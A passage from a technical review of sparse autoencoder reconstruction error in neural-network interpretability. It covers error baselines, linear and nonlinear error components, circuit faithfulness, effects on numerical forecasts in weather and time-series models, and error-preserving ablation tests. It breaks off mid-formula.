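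- Later layers filter out small disturbances. A network that stores features in superposition has to tolerate some interference, perhaps by ignoring any readout below a threshold. A random error changes every readout slightly and stays below the threshold, while an SAE error is concentrated in a few features and exceeds it.

If the last explanation is right, the result would even be a good sign, because it would mean that the model uses the SAE's directions. But that explanation also seems to predict that almost every SAE error should be worse than a random one, and some were only about average.

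### Better baselines

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison with more realistic random errors. They used the difference between two activations from unrelated texts as the direction of the error. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is also such a sum, with some negative weights. In another version, they subtracted two vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real activations.

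Neither version involves x, the activation under test. An earlier study moved x towards another activation. That direction includes −x, so moving along it partly erases what the model had represented. Lee and Heimersheim found that such directions change the output more than differences between two unrelated activations do, which makes them an unfair comparison for SAE errors.

They first confirmed the original finding that SAE reconstructions did much more damage than uniformly random errors of the same length. Most of the gap disappeared against the new baselines, whose average KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE errors. At layer 6, it was nearly the same for SAEs with a wide range of L0. But the agreement varied a lot from layer to layer, and they couldn't explain why. They also studied only GPT-2 small and relied mainly on averages.

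So "pathological" is the wrong word for the typical SAE error, at least at the layers where the new baselines match it. Most of the original gap came from comparing the errors with noise that has little effect on the model. But the new baselines are a low standard, because adding the difference between two unrelated activations inserts features of one text and removes features of another. An SAE error that does as much damage as this is not harmless noise.

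Lee and Heimersheim also lengthened the errors. The KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly, which is another reason not to extrapolate the quadratic formula to long errors. For ordinary SAEs, the curves lay close to the covariance-matched baseline, and errors from SAEs with a lower L0 increased the KL divergence more at the same length. By contrast, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had long errors that increased it only slightly.

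Real activations seem to sit on plateaus, where small changes affect the output less than they would elsewhere. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built by adding up SAE latents don't have such plateaus, even when their statistics and geometry resemble those of real ones. A reconstruction x̂ is also a sum of latents, so some of the damage from splicing it into the model could occur because it is an unusual input for the later layers, regardless of what information it lacks.

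### Separating the error into two parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error consists of, which comparing the damage with a baseline doesn't show. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, they tried to predict the error e from the activation x by fitting a matrix B so that Bx is as close as possible to e. They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error.

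The distinction is useful because different SAE failures should produce different kinds of error. If the SAE has no latent for some feature, that feature's contribution always ends up in e. A matrix can extract this contribution from x if the feature's direction is nearly orthogonal to the others. Errors that depend on which latents are active are harder to predict with a matrix. In the two-dimensional example, x = (1.0, 0.9) activates the diagonal latent and leaves an error of (0.05, −0.05), while x = (1.0, 0.1) activates the horizontal latent and leaves an error of (0, 0.1). The second coordinate of e is (x₂ − x₁)/2 in the first case and x₂ in the second, so no single matrix can compute the error correctly for all inputs of both kinds.

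Engels and colleagues used public SAEs to test the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They excluded the first 200 tokens of each text, which SAEs reconstruct more easily than later ones. This also removed the massive first-token activations that distort FVU. They fitted B on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

B predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Wider SAEs and SAEs with a higher L0 had less predictable errors. Shrinkage explains little of this predictability. The cosine similarity between the linear error and x was about 0.5, but it would be near 1 if the errors were mostly a fixed fraction of x.

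The squared length of the error was even easier to predict. A linear probe on x explained 70% to 95% of its variance. In most layers, this was much more than the token's identity, the length of x or the model's loss on that token could explain. Engels and colleagues argue that this is expected if the error consists largely of missing features. If an error is a sum of orthogonal features, each either absent or present with its own fixed strength s, then its squared length is the sum of s² over the features present. Adding up all the feature directions, each multiplied by its s, gives a probe whose output is exactly this sum.

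The lengths of the nonlinear errors were noticeably less predictable than those of the linear errors, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. As a further test, a new SAE was trained on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B SAE, where the two parts were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error had a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.59, against 0.54 for the linear one, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower for interpretability. Both results support the same interpretation, but the differences are fairly small.

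### Which part harms the output

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the reconstruction error affect the model's output. Engels and colleagues spliced the reconstruction into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and added back one part of the error at a time. Each part reduced the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part. An analyst therefore can't ignore the nonlinear part on the grounds that it contains no recognisable features. The result is an average over ordinary text, so the balance may be different for a particular task.

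In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank as the number of SAE latents grew, while the nonlinear error stayed a nearly constant share of the activation's variance. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the number of latents grew, although there were fewer SAEs to compare. Raising L0 also reduced the nonlinear error.

The same pattern held for individual tokens. Larger SAEs had the most difficulty with the same tokens as smaller ones, so multiplying a small SAE's squared error on a token by a constant predicted a larger SAE's error well. When Engels and colleagues plotted linear and nonlinear error separately for a sample of tokens, the linear error fell as SAE size increased, while the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same. An analyst can therefore use a small SAE to predict, with little compute, which texts a larger one is likely to reconstruct badly.

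### Where the nonlinear part comes from

To account for these results, Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

e = missing features + dense structure + introduced error

Dense structure is anything in the activation that isn't a sum of a few directions, including random noise and features represented nonlinearly. Introduced error arises when the SAE has a latent for a feature but gets the feature's strength or direction wrong. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

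They checked this on artificial activations with known answers. They used SAE reconstructions in place of real activations and removed some latents to simulate missing features. They then added noise to the activation to simulate dense structure and to the reconstruction to simulate introduced error. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of noise added. The method didn't work on sums of random vectors, however, so it depends on the artificial data having the right geometry. Random noise is also only one kind of dense structure, and a feature with a curved representation could well end up in the nonlinear part.

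Engels and colleagues tested whether introduced error comes from a weak encoder that selects the wrong latents. They replaced the encoder with a slower search algorithm that chose latents separately for each activation, and kept the decoder and the number of active latents the same. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

The limit on active latents is another plausible cause. It caused the error in the two-dimensional example, where no better encoder could have reduced it. It would also explain why the nonlinear error falls as L0 rises. The experiments don't rule out inaccurate decoder directions or nonlinear structure in the activations as alternative causes.

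### A circuit that needs the error

The average loss doesn't show whether the error contains the information needed for a specific task. Researchers studied this in Gemma-2-2B with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", which the model must continue with a plural verb ("go") rather than a singular one ("goes"). They represented the computation as a circuit, a graph of the components that contribute to the answer. Its nodes were SAE latents, plus one error node for each SAE at each token position, which contained everything the SAE failed to reconstruct there.

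A circuit's faithfulness is 1 if the circuit alone favors the correct verb as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every node fixed at its average value. Because the score is a ratio, it becomes extreme when the full model barely favors either verb. Keeping only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences on which the model was confident reduced the average faithfulness of one circuit with about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The circuit worked well on about half of these sentences and failed almost completely on the rest.

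The team then replaced the residual-stream error nodes at the last token with their averages, in all layers except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 important latents at layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. The model seems to use information in the earlier errors to compute those later latents. A circuit diagram without the error nodes would show the latents but not what the model computed them from. Removing the errors of the MLP and attention SAEs did much less damage, in line with the Gemma Scope results.

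When the team inserted errors from a sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form. Removing the errors gives the later layers unfamiliar inputs, which could account for some of the damage for reasons unrelated to verbs, but unfamiliar inputs alone wouldn't cause a shift in that particular direction.

It is less clear why a dozen consecutive SAEs failed to capture something as common as grammatical number. The team favours cross-layer superposition as an explanation, in which several layers each contribute part of a feature and no single SAE detects it until the last part has been added. They tried to test this with a dictionary trained on several layers at once, but too many of its latents never became active. The errors might also contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, or weaker duplicates of features that they found. Engels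 and colleagues have some evidence against a simple explanation based on earlier layers. In Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of SAEs on the preceding components predicted only 6% to 10% of the error at layer 20.

The same team also trained linear probes on the errors and could read off properties such as whether a statement was true. An apparent advantage over probes trained on the raw activations disappeared when the team used a more suitable training method. The errors therefore contain readable information, but this experiment gives no reason to prefer them to the raw activations.

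### Structure that is not sparse

*Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (Deng, Jin et al., ICML 2026) examines the possibility that part of the activation is not a sum of a few features. Trained SAEs usually contain some dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspected that these latents were approximating a component that occupies few dimensions but is almost always present.

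A small linear channel added next to the SAE let a component with up to 24 dimensions bypass the sparse code. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With the number of active latents held equal, the remaining latents also did better on tests of whether a few latents are enough to identify a concept.

The component consists largely of the directions with the most variance and a few coordinates with unusually large values. Removing it from the activation multiplied the model's cross-entropy by 7.5. Removing the 24 directions with the most variance, which are geometrically almost the same as the component, multiplied it by only 2.8. Here too, a small difference in direction had a large effect on the output.

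Removing the component multiplied the loss by 7.5, but this factor doesn't measure how much information the component carries. If the original loss was 2 nats, for example, the new loss would be 15, which is worse than uniform guessing, so the removal evidently breaks the later layers. A test on the topics of exam questions is more informative. Classifying the topic from the activations was 98.7% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance without the component. Deleting the 2,048 latents most closely associated with the topics had almost no effect.

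That last result also shows that ordinary SAEs represent much of this component, but spread it redundantly over a great many latents. The component probably affects e indirectly, because the number of active latents is limited and those representing it leave fewer for other features. The massive-activations study found a similar problem in Qwen, where many active latents were partly aligned with a single dominant direction.

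Allowing more active latents per token (a larger k) doesn't necessarily solve this. As k approaches the number of dimensions, an SAE can reduce its error by learning the directions with the most variance and using them on almost every token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found this in GPT-2 small from about k = 256, and especially at k = 512. The latents seemed noticeably less interpretable, and enlarging the dictionary no longer reduced the error much.

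### What to expect from larger SAEs

The three possible sources of error predict different results for an SAE with more latents but the same L0:

| Source of the error | Prediction for a larger SAE | What should reduce the error |
|---|---|---|
| Features not yet learned | The error keeps falling as rarer features get their own latents | More latents and enough data to train them |
| Error introduced by the SAE | Part of the error remains, mostly on the same tokens | A higher L0 or more accurate decoder directions |
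| Structure that is not sparse | Part of the error remains, some of it linearly predictable | A dense channel next to the sparse code |

The evidence suggests that the error contains both missing features and something else. The linear error falls as SAEs get larger, as expected if missing features make up much of it. But the total error doesn't appear to approach zero. OpenAI's researchers found that the squared error of their SAEs followed a power law in the number of latents, plus a constant that they suggested might come from dense structure in the activations.

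Engels and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60. The curve levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain even in an extremely large SAE. Missing features can't explain that remaining error if the SAE eventually learns them all, so dense structure is the most likely explanation. If Engels and colleagues' interpretation is right, the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error.

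These extrapolations are based on SAEs with about 16,000 to 1 million latents, and the constant nonlinear error is clearest in the middle layers. A very rare feature might also need far more latents than any of these SAEs have, so the curve could level off for a while and then fall again. But if the trend continues, switching to a wider SAE with the same sparsity won't be enough to reconstruct a difficult token accurately.

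## Why small errors matter when the model predicts numbers

A language model can give the same answer despite a fair amount of reconstruction error. If the most likely next word is 2 logits ahead of the second most likely, an error that narrows the gap by less than 2 leaves the same word ahead. Even if the word changes, the new one may mean almost the same thing. A forecast of a temperature or a position has less room for error, because even a small change in the number changes the forecast.

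How much an error matters also depends on how the model produces the number. Some models end in a regression layer that outputs a real number. Others output a token that stands for a small range of values, and language models generate the number as digits.

### Regression layers

A linear regression layer takes the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector w, the readout, and adds a constant:

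y = w·x + c

Splicing replaces x with x − e, so the output becomes y − w·e. Any error, however small, shifts the output unless it is perpendicular to w. If there are more layers between the SAE and the output, the gradient of the output with respect to x replaces w, and the formula is accurate only for very small errors.

The shift is proportional to the error's length, whereas the KL divergence from a small error falls with the square of its length. An error one tenth as long in the same direction still causes a tenth of the shift.

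In the two-dimensional example, e was (0.05, −0.05). If the model's output is x₁ − x₂, then w = (1, −1) and w·e = 0.1, which is the whole output. The spliced model therefore outputs 0 instead of 0.1, even though the squared length of e is only 0.28% of that of x. If the output were x₁ + x₂ instead, w·e would be zero and the spliced model would still give exactly 1.9.

Cheon (2026), in *Beyond Linear Superposition*, trained an SAE on the residual stream of SONNY, a small weather transformer, and found a latent that is strongly active during heatwaves in western Europe. Cheon added its decoder direction, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 2, to the raw activations for five days of the June 2019 heatwave. The forecast temperature rose almost exactly in proportion to the factor (r² > 0.99), and at a factor of 2 the European average was 1.42 K higher. An SAE error with a component of 0.1 along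 the same direction, at the same positions, should therefore shift the average by about 0.07 K. The experiment doesn't measure how large the SAE's own errors are along this direction.

### How far a typical error shifts the output

Suppose the activation has 1,000 dimensions, the error has a length of 10 and the readout w has a length of 0.05. The error shifts the prediction most when it points along w, by 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. An error in a random direction causes a shift that is zero on average, with a typical size of 0.5/√1000, or about 0.016. Both errors contribute the same amount to FVU because they are equally long, but the first shifts the prediction about 32 times as much as the second typically does.

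Even partial alignment between the error and w can increase the shift. If 1% of the error's squared length lies along w, the shift is √0.01 × 0.5 = 0.05, about three times the shift from an error in a random direction.

The significance of a 0.016 shift depends on how much the output normally varies. Suppose the coordinates of x are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The total variance is then 1,000 and the squared error is 100, so the FVU is 10%. The output's standard deviation equals the length of w, which is 0.05. The random error therefore shifts the output by 32% of a standard deviation, and the aligned error shifts it by ten standard deviations.

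As a rough rule, if activations and errors both spread evenly over all directions, the typical shift in the output is √FVU times the output's standard deviation. Because FVU measures squared error, an SAE with an FVU of only 1% would still shift the output by 10% of its standard deviation.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the rule can be badly wrong. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B have a total FVU of 0.04%, for which the rule gives a shift of 2%. But the FVU outside the dominant direction is 33%, for which the rule gives 57%. An analyst can't tell which figure is closer to the true shift without knowing which directions the output depends on.

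Errors can also be systematic. Random shifts tend to cancel when an analyst averages many forecasts, but the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty pushes in the same direction every time. If an SAE makes the latent for some quantity 5% too small, and the readout uses that latent's direction, the latent's contribution to the forecast is also 5% too small. Shortening the activations did little harm to GPT-2's word predictions, but in a regression model the length along one direction may be the answer itself. (Layer normalisation before the output can cancel a shortening of the whole vector, but not the shrinkage of one latent relative to the rest.)

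### Binned tokens

Some forecasting models, including Amazon's Chronos, divide the range of possible values into bins and treat each bin as a token. They compute a logit and a probability for every bin, as a language model does for words.

If the forecast is the most likely bin, there is again a margin within which errors don't change it. Suppose bins are 0.1 wide, the bin for 20.3 has a logit of 2.0 and the bin for 20.4 has 1.8. Changing the gap between the logits by less than 0.2 leaves the forecast at 20.3. A larger change that favours 20.4 moves it by one bin. The jump can be much bigger if the model assigns high probability to two distant values, for example because a machine will either stay on or switch off.

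Neighbouring bins often have nearly equal logits, because a model that is unsure of the value gives them almost the same probability. If the probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten bins, the peak bin leads its neighbours by only 0.005 logits, so almost any error can change the top bin, though usually by very little. An error that increases by 0.01 logits from each bin to the next shifts the whole curve by one bin, because the shift equals the slope times the variance, or 0.01 × 100.

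Many forecasting models output the mean of the distribution instead of the most likely bin. The mean has no margin, so even a small error can shift it, much as it can shift the output of a regression layer. For a small error, the shift is approximately the covariance, under the original probabilities, between the bins' values and the changes in their logits.

KL divergence and cross-entropy measure such shifts poorly because they don't depend on the distance between bins. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 50% to 20.3 and 25% each to 20.4 and 30.3. If splicing moves five percentage points from 20.3 to 20.4, the mean rises by 0.005. If the same five points go to 30.3, the mean rises by 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.007 nats in both cases.

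When an error only shifts a bell curve sideways, the KL divergence equals Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the size of the shift and σ is the curve's standard deviation. A divergence of 0.1 nats, which would be a good result for a language model's SAE, therefore corresponds to a shift of 0.45σ. Keeping the shift below 0.1σ requires a divergence below 0.005 nats.

### Written digits

A general-purpose language model, such as the one that forecast the springs in Song and colleagues' study, has to write numbers as text. It chooses each digit separately, or each group of digits if the tokeniser merges them, and each choice has its own margin. When an error crosses a margin, the number changes by at least that digit's place value, not counting any changes in later digits.

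Suppose the original model writes 3.98. A flip in the last digit gives 3.97 or 3.99, which hardly matters. A flip in the first digit turns the 3 into a 4, and the margin between those two digits may well be small because the forecast is so close to 4. If the other digits stayed the same, the result would be 4.98, off by 1. But the model chooses the later digits after writing the 4, so it may write 4.01 instead, off by only 0.03. The later tokens may also make the error larger. A token that ends the number early turns 1250 into 125.

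The usual measure of splicing's effect is cross-entropy on a fixed text, which scores each digit given the correct digits before it. The 9 and the 8 in 3.98 are scored as if the model had written the 3, so this measure doesn't capture how a wrong digit affects the later ones. To measure how splicing changes the number, the analyst has to let the spliced model generate the whole number and compare its value with the original model's.

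Reconstruction error is more likely to change a longer number because any of its digits can flip. If splicing flips each digit with a probability of 2%, and the flips are independent, about 10% of five-digit numbers change. If the analyst splices at every token position, the SAE also alters the model's representations of the earlier measurements. Attention carries those errors to the position where the model predicts the next digit, even if the SAE reconstructs that last position well.

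### Forecasts that feed on themselves

Many models forecast one step at a time and use each forecast as input for the next. An error that shifts one forecast therefore also changes the input to the following one.

As a simple model of this, let splicing add a shift s at every step, and let each step multiply the deviation it inherits by a factor a. After n steps the deviation is

s(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

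With s = 0.016, the random shift from the earlier example, the deviation after 40 steps depends on a. If the shifts all have the same sign and a = 0.9, the effect of earlier shifts fades and the deviation levels off at about 0.16. If a = 1, the shifts add up to 0.64. If a = 1.1, the deviation grows to about 7.1, more than 400 times the shift of a single step. If the signs are random and a = 1, the typical deviation is only about 0.1. A chaotic system such as the weather amplifies small differences, at least until they are as large as its natural variation, so an accurate model of it should do the same.

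GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, forecasts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then starts again from its own forecast. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained SAEs on GraphCast's activations and found a latent that tracks tropical cyclones. They changed that latent's value by a fixed percentage at each of 40 steps in a forecast starting from Hurricane Ida in 2021. With changes between −50% and +10%, the storm became weaker or stronger but kept roughly to its path and died out over land. With a change of +50%, it intensified without limit and became physically impossible.

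Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used one of the same SAEs to study seven storms that had intensified rapidly. They picked a latent associated with convection (rising moist air) and amplified the part of its activation above its storm-free level. They repeated this every six hours for 96 hours and compared each storm's predicted central pressure with a reconstruction of the real weather. Multiplying the excess by 2.5 reduced the pressure error for Ida from 8.9 to 2.6 hPa, but raised it for Typhoon Haishen from 4.9 to 12.9 hPa and barely changed it for Hurricane Patricia.

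These changes were deliberate, and much larger than a typical reconstruction error along one direction has to be. But they suggest that the effect of a repeated error varies a lot with the state of the system. So a small average shift after one step doesn't guarantee that a particular ten-day forecast will change little when the SAE is spliced in. To check that, the analyst has to run the whole forecast with the SAE in place.

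### Why an SAE may reconstruct digits badly

Most SAEs for language models are trained on activations from ordinary text, such as web pages or chat logs. Long tables of measurements are rare in this text, so reconstructing them poorly adds little to the training loss. If one token in a thousand comes from such a table, and these tokens have average reconstruction error, halving their error lowers the total by only 0.05%. Using more latents for common words can usually lower the loss further.

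Evidence from other kinds of unfamiliar input supports this concern. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of GPT-2 on simple children's stories without typos, and trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. When they put a typo in every word of new stories, the number of different latents that activated over a story at layer 6 rose by nearly 30%. An SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on chat logs, also activated more latents when the researchers put typos into exam questions.

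Suresh and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs often raise the reconstruction error as well. They used SAEs with an L1 penalty, which can activate extra latents. A TopK SAE can activate only a fixed number, so whatever the extra latents would have captured probably ends up in the error term e.

Typos were new to both the small GPT-2 and its SAE, whereas a large language model has usually been trained on a great many numbers. The model may process a table of measurements competently while its SAE, trained on far less text, has few latents for that processing. The SAE would then fail on the computation that the analyst wants to explain. This is plausible, but the typo experiments don't test it.

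Series of measurements also tend to be long, and Anders and Bloom's test of GPT-2 showed that long inputs are a problem for SAEs trained on short passages.

The obvious remedy is to train the SAE on activations from the numerical task itself, but this can take a lot of data. The loss of MacMillan and Ouellette's GraphCast SAEs levelled off only after training on at least 20 years of six-hourly weather maps, or about 1.2 billion activation vectors. If such an SAE isn't available, the analyst can at least measure FVU and the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction separately on tokens that contain digits, since an average over ordinary text is a poor guide to either on those tokens.

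### What studies of forecasting models measured

Several research groups have trained SAEs for models that predict numbers. The most useful single result would be how much the forecast changes after replacing only the activation with its reconstruction. Only one of the studies discussed here reports this value.

In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) studied PatchTST, a transformer that cuts a time series into short overlapping segments and treats each segment as a token. They trained SAEs on its activations for three datasets of measurements from electrical power equipment (ETTh1, ETTh2 and ETTm1) and one weather dataset. Their own design, TSAE, has some latents that all the measured variables share and others that belong to one variable. It uses a gated encoder to limit shrinkage and a penalty to discourage the active latents from changing between neighbouring segments that look alike.

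After the main training, they fine-tuned TSAE for a short time with an extra term in the loss:

mean of (spliced forecast − original forecast)² / variance of the original forecasts

They report a "normalized forecast-reconstruction error", which appears to be this same ratio. For TSAE it was 0.0051 on ETTh1, 0.0027 on ETTh2, 0.0050 on ETTm1 and 0.0025 on the weather data. The square root gives the typical shift as a share of the forecasts' standard deviation, which is easier to interpret:

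| SAE type | ETTh1 | ETTh2 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAE | 7.1% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 7.3% | 6.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Gated | 8.0% | 6.1% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| JumpReLU | 9.0% | 6.9% | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| TopK | 10.4% | 6.8% | 9.0% | 6.8% |

So splicing alone typically moves these forecasts by 5% to 10% of their normal variation. If the forecast temperatures at some site had a standard deviation of 5 °C, the shift would be 0.25 to 0.5 °C. The SAEs weren't especially sparse, with about 190 to 310 of 2,048 latents active per token, and sparser ones would probably do worse.

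TSAE had the smallest shift on all four datasets, but it was also the only SAE that Liu and Xie fine-tuned to preserve the forecast. Their experiments don't show how much of its advantage comes from fine-tuning and how much from its design. On ETTh1, TSAE improved only slightly on the ordinary L1 SAE. For DLinear, a much simpler forecaster built from linear layers, a gated SAE without fine-tuning had a smaller shift than TSAE (8.3% against 8.9%).

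The results also confirm that lower activation error does not reliably mean lower forecast error. On the weather data, the L1 SAE reconstructed the activations better than the gated SAE, but its squared forecast error was 19% higher. On ETTm1, JumpReLU had a lower activation error than TopK but a higher forecast error. The differences are modest, and the SAEs in each pair had different numbers of active latents, but the direction of the activation error evidently matters here too.

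PatchTST produces its whole forecast in one pass, so these figures include no feedback from one step to the next. The SAEs were also trained on at most 30,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the data used for the GraphCast SAEs, so more data might reduce the shift.

*TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE to reconstruct the input series instead of the activations. The method works even when the forecaster's internals are hidden, but it can't show what the forecaster represents internally. Reconstruction error is still a problem, because the forecaster may produce a different forecast from the rebuilt series. The training loss therefore includes the squared difference between the forecasts for the original and rebuilt series.

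The main results from Oublal and colleagues don't isolate this difference. They report a faithfulness score, which is the squared change in the prediction after the SAE rebuilds the input without its most relevant latents, with higher scores counted as better. The change is measured from the prediction for the original input, so the score mixes the effect of removing the latents with the effect of imperfect reconstruction. If reconstruction alone shifts a forecast by 0.3 and the removal adds another 0.1, the score is 0.16, but the removal alone would give 0.01. A bad SAE could therefore score well in principle. Reconstruction error doesn't seem to have dominated in practice, because the score fell by 38% on a synthetic dataset when they dropped the loss term that keeps predictions from reconstructed inputs close to the original predictions.

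The weather studies avoid the problem or leave it open. GraphCast is a graph neural network, not a transformer, but each layer adds its update to a running vector at each of 40,962 points around the globe, much like a residual stream. MacMillan and Ouellette plot how the error in reconstructing these vectors falls as the number of active latents grows, but they don't report how that error affects the forecast. When they changed the cyclone latent, they added the original reconstruction error back in so that it couldn't disturb the forecast. This makes their storm experiments more trustworthy, but it also means the experiments don't show how well the latents alone would predict the weather.

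Cheon compared an ordinary ReLU SAE for SONNY with one that learns a separate activation curve for each latent. The new design had a higher FVU, 15.8% against 13.4%, but used 975 of its 1,024 latents instead of 566. Cheon considers this a good trade, but doesn't report how splicing changes the temperatures, so it's unclear whether the trade is good for forecasting. The rough √FVU rule would give shifts of 40% of the output's standard deviation for the new design and 37% for the ordinary one. Both are far above the values for PatchTST, but the rule assumes evenly spread errors and could easily be off by a large factor. The heatwave experiment doesn't resolve this because it changed the raw activations directly, without passing them through the SAE.

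Gu and Last don't report the effect of splicing alone either, or say whether they kept the reconstruction error in place during their interventions. But they show how much a single direction can matter. One latent in the GraphCast SAE is active at fixed points of the model's internal grid, whatever the weather. Setting it to zero increased the error in 48-hour forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, by 1.50 metres, or 19%. Removing another latent that covers a similar area increased the error by almost nothing.

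The grid latent doesn't match any recognisable atmospheric quantity, so an analyst looking for physical features might well dismiss it. If an SAE failed to learn it, its contribution would become part of the reconstruction error e. The remaining latents might still look complete and physically sensible, even as the spliced forecast became noticeably worse.

| Study | Forecasting model | What the SAE reconstructs | Forecast change from reconstruction alone |
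|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xie | PatchTST | Activations | 0.25% to 0.51% of the forecasts' variance for TSAE |
| Oublal and colleagues | Several | Input series | Part of the training loss; main results give a faithfulness score |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | GraphCast | Activations | Not reported |
| Cheon | SONNY | Activations | Not reported |
| Gu and Last | GraphCast | Activations | Not reported |

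This evidence is thin because the one measured value comes from small forecasters that make a single pass, and it doesn't cover a model that takes its own output as input. PatchTST, GraphCast and SONNY also output real numbers directly, so the earlier claims about bins and written digits follow only from how those outputs work. How much those claims matter in practice depends on margins that someone would have to measure in each model.

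### How small a shift is small enough

To decide whether an SAE preserves a numerical output, the analyst should compare the model's original forecast with its forecast when the SAE's reconstruction is spliced in, in the units of the quantity. Comparing the spliced forecast only with the true value can hide the shift between the two forecasts. If the shift is unrelated to the model's own error and half as large as that error, splicing raises the root-mean-square error by only 12%. If it is a tenth as large, the increase is 0.5%, which most tests would miss. Splicing can even make a forecast more accurate, but the reconstruction still misrepresents the model.

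The tolerance for error should depend on the claim. An SAE that shifts a model's temperature predictions by 0.3 °C may be good enough to explain why the model predicts 4 °C of warming, but not why it predicts that tomorrow will be 0.2 °C warmer than today. The shifts should therefore be compared with the smallest effect the analyst wants to explain. A reasonable rule would require 95% of them to be less than a tenth of that effect. The exact thresholds are arbitrary, and the analyst should choose them before looking at the results.

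The error tolerance also has a sensible lower limit, which is about half a bin or half a unit in the last digit for binned or rounded outputs, and the variation between repeated runs for long forecasts. Gu and Last list two sets of pressure errors for their seven storms without any intervention, and the two sets differ by 0.02 to 0.28 hPa. Repeated runs, including those with interventions, agreed to within 0.5 hPa. A tolerance of 0.1 hPa would therefore be too strict for this kind of comparison.

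A single average can't show that an SAE meets the tolerance. The signed mean shift shows systematic bias such as shrinkage, and the highest percentiles of the error show the few forecasts that splicing makes badly wrong. For repeated forecasts, both measures should extend to the longest lead time in the analysis. For binned tokens and written digits, it also helps to report the share of forecasts that change at all, because a model that usually gives exactly the same number but occasionally misses by 100 can have the same average error as one that is always slightly off.

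## Testing features causally when the reconstruction is imperfect

A latent can be active during every storm in the data without influencing the forecast. To test for influence, researchers change the latent's value, run the later layers and see how the output changes. The most common test is ablation, which sets the latent to zero. Reconstruction error can spoil the test, because in the simplest design the latent's measured effect includes the damage from splicing in the reconstruction.

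### How the splice cost enters an ablation test

In that design, the analyst encodes x, sets one latent to zero, decodes the rest, and runs the later layers on the result. The analyst then compares the output with that of the untouched model. But the activation has lost both the latent's contribution, zd, and the error e.

Let M(x) be the model's output, or a score calculated from it, when the activation is x. The measured effect has two parts:

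M(x̂ − zd) − M(x) = [M(x̂ − zd) − M(x̂)] + [M(x̂) − M(x)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of removing the latent from the spliced model. The right-hand bracket is the effect of splicing alone, which is the same for every latent. A latent that never activates on the test data has no effect, but its score on this test would equal the effect of splicing alone.

The two-dimensional example shows how misleading this can be. Its activation is x = (1.0, 0.9), the diagonal latent contributes (0.95, 0.95), and e = (0.05, −0.05). Suppose the model outputs x₁ − x₂, which is 0.1. The latent adds the same amount to both coordinates, so it can't affect their difference, and the 0.1 comes entirely from e. But setting the latent to zero and decoding gives (0, 0), which removes e too. The output falls to 0, so the latent seems to be responsible for all of it.

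### Two designs that avoid the problem

One solution is to compare the ablated model with the spliced model instead of the untouched one. Both runs lack the reconstruction error e, so they differ only in the ablated latent. This takes one extra run, because the same spliced run is the baseline for every latent.

The alternative is an error-preserving intervention. It follows from writing out the identity x = x̂ + e in full:

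x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + e

If the analyst changes one latent's value from z to z′ and leaves every other term alone, including e, the new activation is

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d

To ablate a latent, the analyst sets z′ to 0, which gives x′ = x − zd. If z′ = z, then x′ = x and the output doesn't change, so the result excludes the effect of replacing x with its reconstruction. The analyst doesn't need to calculate the reconstruction error e. The SAE supplies only the latent's value z and direction d. This resembles steering, where a researcher adds a chosen direction to the raw activation without an SAE. To change several latents at once, the analyst adds their changes together.

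In the two-dimensional example, both designs correctly give the diagonal latent an effect of zero. They always agree when the output is a linear function of the activation. In a transformer they can differ, because the later layers may respond differently to the same change when they start from x̂ instead of x. For example, a latent may look essential in the spliced model only because the SAE's reconstruction omits a second copy of the same information. The error-preserving intervention is therefore better for claims about how the model normally works, while the spliced comparison is better for studying how the latents behave without the error.

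The choice of score also matters. Suppose an analyst measures the KL divergence from the original model twice, once with splicing alone and once with splicing and ablation, and subtracts the two. Under the quadratic formula for small changes, the difference is

½z² dᵀFd + z dᵀFe

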